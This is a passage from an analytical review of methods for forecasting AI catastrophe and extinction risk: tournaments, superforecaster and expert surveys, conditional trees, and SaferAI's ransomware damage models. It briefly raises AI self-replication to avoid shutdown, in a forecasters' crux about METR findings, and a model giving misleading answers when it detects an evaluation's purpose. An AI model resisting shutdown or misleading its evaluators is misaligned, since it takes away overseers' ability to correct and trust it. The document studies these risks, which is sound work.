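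Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2035. AI-generated propaganda and constant surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust in the media and in government. Criminals use AI to break into household devices, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The story involves no superintelligence, and none of these harms alone would have been an existential catastrophe.

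A forecaster who gave each harm its own branch could conclude that the total risk was close to zero, because the danger comes from how earlier harms change the effect of later ones. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a major shock, and that a healthy society has a 0.1% chance of failing to recover from one. Over 50 years, the risk of permanent collapse is about 0.25%. If years of smaller harms have raised the chance of failing to recover to 5%, the risk is about 12%. The shocks are no more frequent, so a tree that lists only shocks and assumes today's resilience would not show the increase.

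Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a crisis in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That is a good reason to expect a wider collapse, but it does not show that survivors could never rebuild.

A second objection is that nobody can predict how so many small harms will interact. Kasirzadeh regards this complexity as realistic and proposes studying it with computer simulations. Kasirzadeh gives no probability for this pathway but sees no inherent reason to think it less likely than a sudden takeover. That is a reason to include the pathway in an estimate, but without simulations or comparable cases, a forecaster has little basis for choosing a number. Carlsmith's 5% covers only power-seeking AI, so someone estimating the total risk from AI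 would have to add the accumulative pathway, leaving out any wars or cyberattacks already counted elsewhere.

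## What forecasting studies show about the two methods

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Researchers can then compare the accuracy of people who start from base rates with that of people who reason from the details of the case. But most of the scored questions looked only a few months or years ahead, and no one could score forecasts of human extinction after it happened.

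### Comparison classes in short-range tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world politics and economics. One question asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions were generally about events between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability would be between 10% and 90%. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

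The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower scores are better. In its simplest form, this is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.3², or 0.09.

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a training course that took at most an hour. The course taught them to look for base rates in "comparison classes", another name for reference classes. In each of the four years, trained forecasters who worked alone scored 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters who worked alone. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes this experiment as especially compelling. But the course also covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models and avoiding common biases,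 so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from comparison classes.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class, and those who ticked it more often were more accurate. But people often misremember how they reached a judgment, so Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, examined the reasons forecasters had written down at the time. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention, which is an inside view. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which is the start of an outside view.

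Karvetski and colleagues trained a computer model to recognise comparison classes from words such as "average", "last" and "highest". They used it to score explanations from two sets of tournaments, along with a second program that measured how far each writer grappled with opposing arguments:

| | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 485 online workers | 1,948 (counting each person once per year) |
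| Explanations | 27,507 | 69,263 |
| Correlation between accuracy and comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Correlation between accuracy and weighing opposing arguments | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Forecasters who used comparison classes were more accurate on average, but most of the differences in accuracy between people had other sources. The squared correlation, which gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, was about 3% for comparison classes and accuracy in 2019 and 10% in the Good Judgment Project. Some of the link may also reflect general effort, because the best forecasters wrote longer explanations, which had more room for comparison classes. In both datasets, however, comparison classes predicted accuracy significantly better than explanation length did.

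The tick boxes were a poor measure. In the fourth year, accuracy correlated at 0.15 with the boxes and 0.33 with the model's scores. In the last row of the table, people who weighed opposing arguments did about as well as people who used comparison classes, which is also a reason not to credit base rates alone.

### Breaking a question into parts

There is less evidence on whether breaking a question into parts helps. The closest thing to a direct test is the first year of the Good Judgment Project, when the researchers also ran a course on scenarios. It taught forecasters to make the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100%, challenge their assumptions, identify the main causes and consider the best and worst cases. Compared with the 152 people who took neither course, the 119 who took the course on base rates and probability scored 10% better, and the 113 who took the scenario course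 scored 11% better.

Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than the correlations, but it is still rough. The scenario course did not teach people to multiply the probabilities of the steps to a disaster or add up the probabilities of the different routes to it, and both courses warned about biases. The project merged the two courses in the second year, so its later results do not show the separate effect of each.

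A forecaster can also split a long period into short ones. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% each year and the years were independent, the chance of at least one war in a century would be 63%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe two tempting shortcuts, adding the yearly chances to get 100% and averaging them to get 1%. They note that people in experiments have repeatedly underestimated how fast risk builds up, so someone who judges a whole century at once may underestimate the risk. Splitting the century into years would correct this only if the yearly figures were right.

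Nobody can yet check whether splitting the question into parts makes forecasts of AI risk more accurate. Superforecasters judged Carlsmith's six premises as well as the overall risk, but the outcome needed to compare the two approaches is decades away.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (A summary by Hadshar, written with the institute, reverses these totals, but 88 superforecasters answered the tournament's AI questions.) The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

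Participants refined their forecasts and reasons over four stages by working with teams of other forecasters. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to pay participants for long-range forecasts, so it rewarded these by "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted each other's forecasts and earned more if those predictions were right.

These were the median forecasts for AI:

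| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Four months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between the groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is less puzzling if people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that no result would embarrass them for decades, than if they sifted the evidence methodically. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long term, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

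Participants suggested some simpler reasons in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and waiting more than a week for replies. Another doubted that written comments suited such complicated topics. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

In Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments, both groups of forecasters used outside and inside views. Those who thought the risk was low pointed to the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI, but they also reasoned about a specific scenario, arguing that an AI would have little incentive to hunt down people in remote places. Those who thought the risk was high listed mechanisms such as engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, but they also pointed out that recent AI progress had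 been faster than people had predicted.

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests they saw the world as more fragile in general. The experts were also not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority.

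Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate in the top fifth was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right, because the top fifth of the AI experts was five people. The superforecasters also did better mainly because they predicted one another well, which is easier in a small group whose members often discuss forecasts.

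After the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction caused by AI without this assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' figure was about twice the superforecasters', compared with nine times in the 2100 forecasts made without the assumption. However, the later question covered extinction from any cause, and superforecasters had already put that risk at 1% by 2100. The wider question could account for much of their increase.

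### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers showed them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

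The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples people saw. People may think of odds as suited to rare events and percentages to ordinary ones, or they may have chosen a number close to the examples. Giving another group the same examples as percentages would help separate these explanations.

Nobody ran this test on the experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among experts, most of whom had already formed a view. Even a much smaller effect would matter, because if the odds format had lowered the experts' answers only tenfold, their 3% for extinction from AI would have been 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

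In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute described another reason why estimates of very small probabilities are unstable. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but once asked to think about it, they treat it as much more likely than it is. A survey about extinction has to make people think about it, so the questions may raise their estimates.

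These effects are a bigger problem for a fault tree built from judged probabilities than for a count of past cases, because the answer format doesn't change a count of 81 safe inventions. But a forecaster who starts from the count must still judge how far to adjust it for AI, and the answer format could affect that judgment too.

### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been answered by events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results with what participants had predicted in 2022. Four questions concerned AI's performance on tests, and both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

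| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figures were 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. All four results probably came about because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than one result alone. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1.

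Forecasters who expected faster progress were not always more accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Superforecasters had expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The experts may have done better on AI partly because experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, and AI did progress rapidly.

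Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

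Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median forecasts seemed slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence was weak, and they did not beat the trend rule.

The success of these rules favours outside views, since both use only the past record. But the institute explains that they did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will look very accurate until the year of a catastrophe. Both rules would always give human extinction a probability of zero. Forecasters who count past inventions try to solve this problem with a prior.

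The tournament's organisers did not assign anyone to use one method or the other, so the tournament could compare people but not methods. Superforecasters, who use comparison classes more than most people, gave lower figures than the experts on the AI questions, but this does not discredit outside views. A forecaster could have compared the tests with slow-moving technologies or with AI's own recent scores, and both comparisons are outside views. The experts' better forecasts do not support scenario enumeration either, because predicting a test score doesn't require a list of routes to disaster.

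The institute had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A forecast of extinction depends on how capable AI will become, as a forecast of a 2025 test score does, but it also depends on whether people can control AI and whether they would survive if they failed.

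AI progress has continued to surprise forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and they did so slightly.

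Some other accuracy checks include too few sceptics for a comparison with worried forecasters. In the exercise described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, from machines that could do every task better than people.

### Forecasts that take decades to check

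A few forecasts have run long enough to test accuracy over decades. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked specialists and generalists to forecast two things that change slowly, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They could score the last answers in 2022. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they were no better at predicting border changes, even in the shorter forecasts. Accuracy also fell faster with time on border changes.

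Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single rare event can therefore decide which group looks more accurate, even over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues present the results as a starting point for better studies, because the samples were small, the participants had little time and the probability scale was flawed.

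Extinction is much harder to study than border changes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Testing forecasts of small probabilities also takes many trials. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of the disasters happens, the second forecaster looks better, but there was a 37% chance of this even if the first was right. The IARPA tournament mostly avoided this difficulty by choosing questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%.

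### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive approach with the 22 people in the two groups whose estimates were 20% and 0.12%. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

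At the start, the two groups' median estimates of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.10% and 25%. By the end, they were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

The participants looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these would be settled by 2030. The answer to one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of participants, or about 5%. Another strong crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. This finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%.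 But the sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance, so it added less than 0.01 percentage points to the change they expected in their estimate.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would do severe harm within 1,000 years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Severe harm included extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being. The groups differed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the concerned group expected in 2045 and the sceptics in 2450.

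If a constant yearly risk produced a total risk of 30% over 1,000 years, the total by 2100 would be 2.7%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is far lower, so they must have expected most of the danger to come after 2100 or to fall short of an existential catastrophe.

Different starting assumptions explained much of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which made the rapid extinction of humanity seem unlikely, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups took an outside view but used different reference classes.

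The groups also disagreed about method. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much in predicting the future. One commenter on the institute's results suggested that this followed from the positions themselves, because people who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the record, while those who expect a break with the past have to explain what would cause it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Neither comment shows which group is right about AI, but the second gives the concerned group a good reason to test its arguments one step at a time.

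### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a way to find steps that forecasters can test. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe it as a simplified Bayesian network made of forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each gave a probability that AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. The interviewees then named events that would change their estimate significantly and that had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

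McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 precise questions. They asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how their estimate of the risk of extinction would change if the event did or did not happen. They used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which depends on how much a forecaster expects to learn from the question's answer.

The average size of the change is a simple way to see how this works. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and considers two questions:

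| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.8 percentage points |
| B | 1% | 10% | 0.91% | 0.18 percentage points |

A "yes" to question B would be much more alarming, but question A is more informative because a "yes" is far more likely. In each row, weighting the risk after each answer by the chance of that answer gives the original 1%, as the law of total probability requires. The exercise therefore also checks whether a forecaster's figures are consistent.

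McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from their trees with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative. The best question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. It was about 6% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best website question. Another good question was whether AI systems would shut many people in a country out of voting, housing, jobs or their own money.

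The superforecasters tended to learn most from questions about concrete harm. Experts also valued questions about whether people had managed to align AI. This fits the adversarial collaboration, where sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger and were less persuaded by theory.

The comparison has some limits. Popular websites choose questions for many reasons, and rarely to learn as much as possible about extinction. Only eight people rated most of the questions, and they were predicting how they would change their minds, which they may not do as they predicted. The method also took more than 20 interviews. It still gives forecasters a practical way to combine the two approaches. They can use scenarios to decide what to watch for, then replace some of their guesses with observations as the answers arrive.

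### Views in 2026

The best-known older surveys asked AI researchers when machines would match people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Different people answered each survey, so the change could reflect new evidence, a different sample or the old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away.

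The Forecasting Research Institute now asks a fixed panel the same questions repeatedly to separate these possibilities, and describes the panel in *Introducing LEAP*. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The share of experts who saw AI becoming "the technology of the century" as the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53% among those who had answered that question before. Superforecasters moved in the same direction.

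The panel expects AI to matter more, but most of its members still think a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than 10% of people within five years, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 0.35% and 5%. The two groups contain different people, so the difference does not show that any individual has become less worried.

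The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. Its dashboard, described in *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), combines several models' forecasts of catastrophic risks every week. The models search for evidence, explain their answers, and estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or more slowly than expected. Using models lets a forecaster ask the same question in many forms, which would be slow and expensive with people.

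Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Researchers do not yet know how much of this skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Every step in a chain like Carlsmith's is also a conditional question, and researchers will not be able to check most of the answers for decades.

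## Scenario models that start from observed frequencies

Unlike extinction caused by AI, cybercrime happens every day, and victims, police forces and security companies record some of the damage. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used such records to model specific harms from AI. These models divide a harm into steps, as a fault tree does, but take as many numbers as possible from past cases.

The most detailed of these models come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps: choose scenarios, split them into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose tests of AI ability, estimate AI's effect and combine the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, estimating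 the yearly damage from each without AI and then with AI of a given ability.

### Choosing scenarios and splitting them into factors

The team defined each scenario by its attacker, its victim and the method of attack. The attackers ranged from amateurs to the most capable government agencies. There were 560 possible combinations. The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, that closely resembled another or that AI would do little to help. Nine remained, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments spying on each other.

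This selection favours familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues accept that AI could make new kinds of attack possible, but expect these to be a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That expectation may be reasonable for ordinary crime, but an unprecedented catastrophe could easily be among the attacks they left out.

Each scenario combines four factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

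AI could affect any of the four factors, and the effects multiply. If it raised each factor by 20%, the total would roughly double, since 1.2<sup>4</sup> is 2.07.

Murray and colleagues divided an attack into steps and gave each step a probability of success, assuming the previous one had succeeded. Narrow questions are easier for experts to answer, and the answers show which steps stop the most attacks. But a detailed model can miss routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. Models of this kind normally include a "leak" probability for such routes. They set theirs to zero for simplicity, which has the same effect as leaving the "other" box in a fault tree empty.

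### A ransomware example

In one scenario, a criminal gang of about ten people copies a company's data, locks its computers and demands a ransom. The victims are companies with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. These are the estimates without AI:

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 | Reports on criminal groups, plus assumptions |
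| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | Judgement about staffing and past successes |
| Chance of success | | 6.4% | | Product of the estimates for each step |
| Average ransom paid per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 | Surveys of victims, plus assumptions |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million | Surveys of victims |

The last two rows add up to about $0.8 million per successful attack, so the total is

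10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

Recovery costs have the most direct data, a figure of $638,000 for companies of about this size from a security company's survey. Estimating the ransom took more guesswork. Murray and colleagues started with the survey's typical payment of $106,000 and scaled it up to an average of $550,000, using the ratio of mean to median in earlier figures. They then multiplied that average by 30%, the share of victims who pay.

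The number of attempts is harder to estimate because few failed attacks become public. The team estimated 150 attempts a year from the gangs' working hours, 350 from reported successes, and 400 from the income a gang would need to keep going. They settled on 200.

The middle calculation relies on an uncertain reading of the records. The team took them to show three or four successes per criminal per year, or about 35 per gang, and divided by an assumed success rate of 10%. But some of the records count successes per "affiliate", a word the team uses elsewhere for a whole gang. The scenario's damage is $280 million if a gang has 35 successes a year, but $28 million if it has 3.5. The team's final figures imply about 13 successes per gang per year.

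They also checked the result against a known total. Their figures imply that these gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. The gangs contain about 100 of an estimated 3,000 ransomware criminals, so if all the criminals earned the same, the worldwide total would be about $600 million. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. Assuming 35 successes per gang would give about $1.7 billion, and assuming 3.5 would give about $170 million, so the check supports the team's choice. It cannot test the number of attempts and the success rate separately, because doubling one and halving the other would leave the ransom total unchanged.

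### Estimating what AI adds

The $102 million is the damage from human criminals working without useful help from AI. To estimate what AI adds, SaferAI had to rely much more on judgement, because there is little direct evidence of how much AI raises the success rate of real attacks.

The team used tests of AI ability as indirect evidence. They examined more than 20 and kept two, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws in software. For each factor, the team asked experts to estimate its value if criminals had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

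Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to take part agreed. For the ransomware scenario, each judged ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a low and a high figure, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers in a session led by superforecasters and answered again. According to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this single scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

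For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five experts instead of asking real ones. When they tested this on the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total damage were also much higher, in some cases more than ten times the model's. The agreement on probabilities therefore gives little reason to trust the model's totals for the other scenarios.

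### Simulating the total

Multiplying the most likely values gives a single number and hides the uncertainty. SaferAI instead used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each factor from its range and multiplies them. The results show how often the product falls above or below any given amount. In each round, the computer takes all the values from the same expert, so the simulation can reflect an expert's pessimism about several factors at once.

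The simulated average can differ a good deal from the simple product. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the number of gangs could not be below 1 or above 40, its average would be (1 + 40 + 40)/6, or 13.5, even though the most likely number is 10. Treating the attempts and the damage in the same way, and keeping the success rate at 6.4%, raises the total from $102 million to about $180 million. (SaferAI's low and high figures are not absolute limits, so this is only an approximation.)

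The width of a range can therefore change the result even if the best guess stays the same. With the best late-2025 AI, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two: espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, and they often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Narrowing the range for the gangs to between 5 and 15, for example, would lower the average from 13.5 to 10 without changing the most likely number. Narrower ranges may therefore account for part of the apparent fall in damage.

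The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. They have not yet tested the models against records of real incidents, and the models assume that companies' defences stay the same as AI improves.

### Whether to ask for the total directly

One commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* suggested asking cybersecurity experts directly how much damage a new AI model would do in a year. An expert could then allow for effects that SaferAI's calculation leaves out, such as more criminals joining in if attacks become more profitable. If AI doubled the success rate and so doubled the number of gangs, the damage would rise fourfold, but a calculation with a fixed number of gangs would show it only doubling. Companies that lose more money may also improve their defences, which would reduce the damage.

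SaferAI replied that experts had found narrow questions easier, and that some older studies had obtained better estimates by splitting a question into parts. Experts asked for a total might also each imagine a different attack. But SaferAI was unsure whether the gain from better answers would outweigh the errors introduced by combining them.

The commenter doubted that easier agreement was an advantage. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and in SaferAI's method the organisers decide that. SaferAI hopes to ask for both kinds of estimate and compare them, but has lacked the time and money. Until someone does, there is little evidence about which kind is more accurate for AI. The detailed model is still useful for showing which factors add most to the damage and where the experts disagree.

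### Models for setting thresholds

Some industries set numerical limits on risk. US aviation rules require the most dangerous kinds of aircraft failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to set comparable limits for AI. In their workshop paper later that year, Jackson and colleagues compare this proposal with SaferAI's:

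| | Scenario-based estimation (SaferAI) | Bayesian networks for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much damage would this kind of attack do in a year? | Is the risk high enough to require action, such as an audit or a pause in releasing the AI? |
| What the model covers | The steps of a particular attack | Attackers, defences and other conditions that jointly determine the risk |
| Main result | A range for yearly damage | A probability that the threat crosses the threshold |
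| Main difficulties | Narrow scenarios; fixed defences | Many probabilities to estimate; no feedback loops |

SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks for its calculations, so the proposals differ mainly in content and purpose. A standard Bayesian network can't include feedback loops, because its arrows can never lead back to where they started. This matters because attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

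A third approach avoids precise probabilities. Murray and colleagues describe a framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts the nuclear industry's method of probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Assessors examine an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the parts of society it could affect, then trace how each could lead to harm. This covers more possibilities than choosing a few scenarios in advance, though Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

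Assessors place each harm in one of several broad bands for likelihood and for severity, which runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. The bands span orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The suggested formula for likelihood is

P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it | it exists) × P(harm | misuse).

Suppose an assessor puts these at 50%, 2% and 1%. The product is 1 in 10,000. If each of the last two could be three times higher or lower, the product could range from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,100. A broad band conveys this uncertainty better than a single figure, but it may not show whether a safety measure has halved the risk.

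### What the EU asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to estimate and model the systemic risks of their most advanced AI. The risks it lists are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that a test score is only an input to a risk model, which must also show how the tested ability could lead to harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be.

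Measure 3.3 of the Code requires "state of the art" modelling methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. Two companies could therefore try in good faith to follow the Code and still produce estimates that nobody can compare. Touzet and colleagues add that society has yet to decide who should build the models, who should audit them and how much risk is acceptable.

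### Open questions from the workshop

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop saw many current models as lower bounds on the risk, because each covers only some of the ways AI could do harm. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that a system is safe. There is also no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is complete enough. This is a bigger problem for loss of control, which has no past cases to suggest which scenarios to include.

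A second question is who should supply the estimates. Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Superforecasters might help, but nobody has shown that their skill extends to narrow technical questions, such as how much a particular AI ability would help with one step of an attack. Language models are cheaper and faster, but using them to judge the danger of similar systems is circular. A model might also give misleading answers if it detected the purpose of the questions.

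The third question is how to validate a model of something that has not happened. The workshop suggested checking parts of the model. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give one group access to an AI system and compare how well that group and a group without access complete a task. Researchers could compare such results with the experts' estimates for the same step. They could also vary each of the model's inputs to see which ones change its output most.

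Many participants expected the field to need several models instead of one. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank two safety measures in the same order, which could be enough to choose a measure. The shared ranking is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or assume that defences never change.

### Learning from near misses

The nuclear industry uses precursor analysis, which treats near misses as data when there are few or no catastrophes to count. Analysts take a real event, such as the failure of a backup pump, and use an event tree to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. A 1982 report on events at American plants was an early example.

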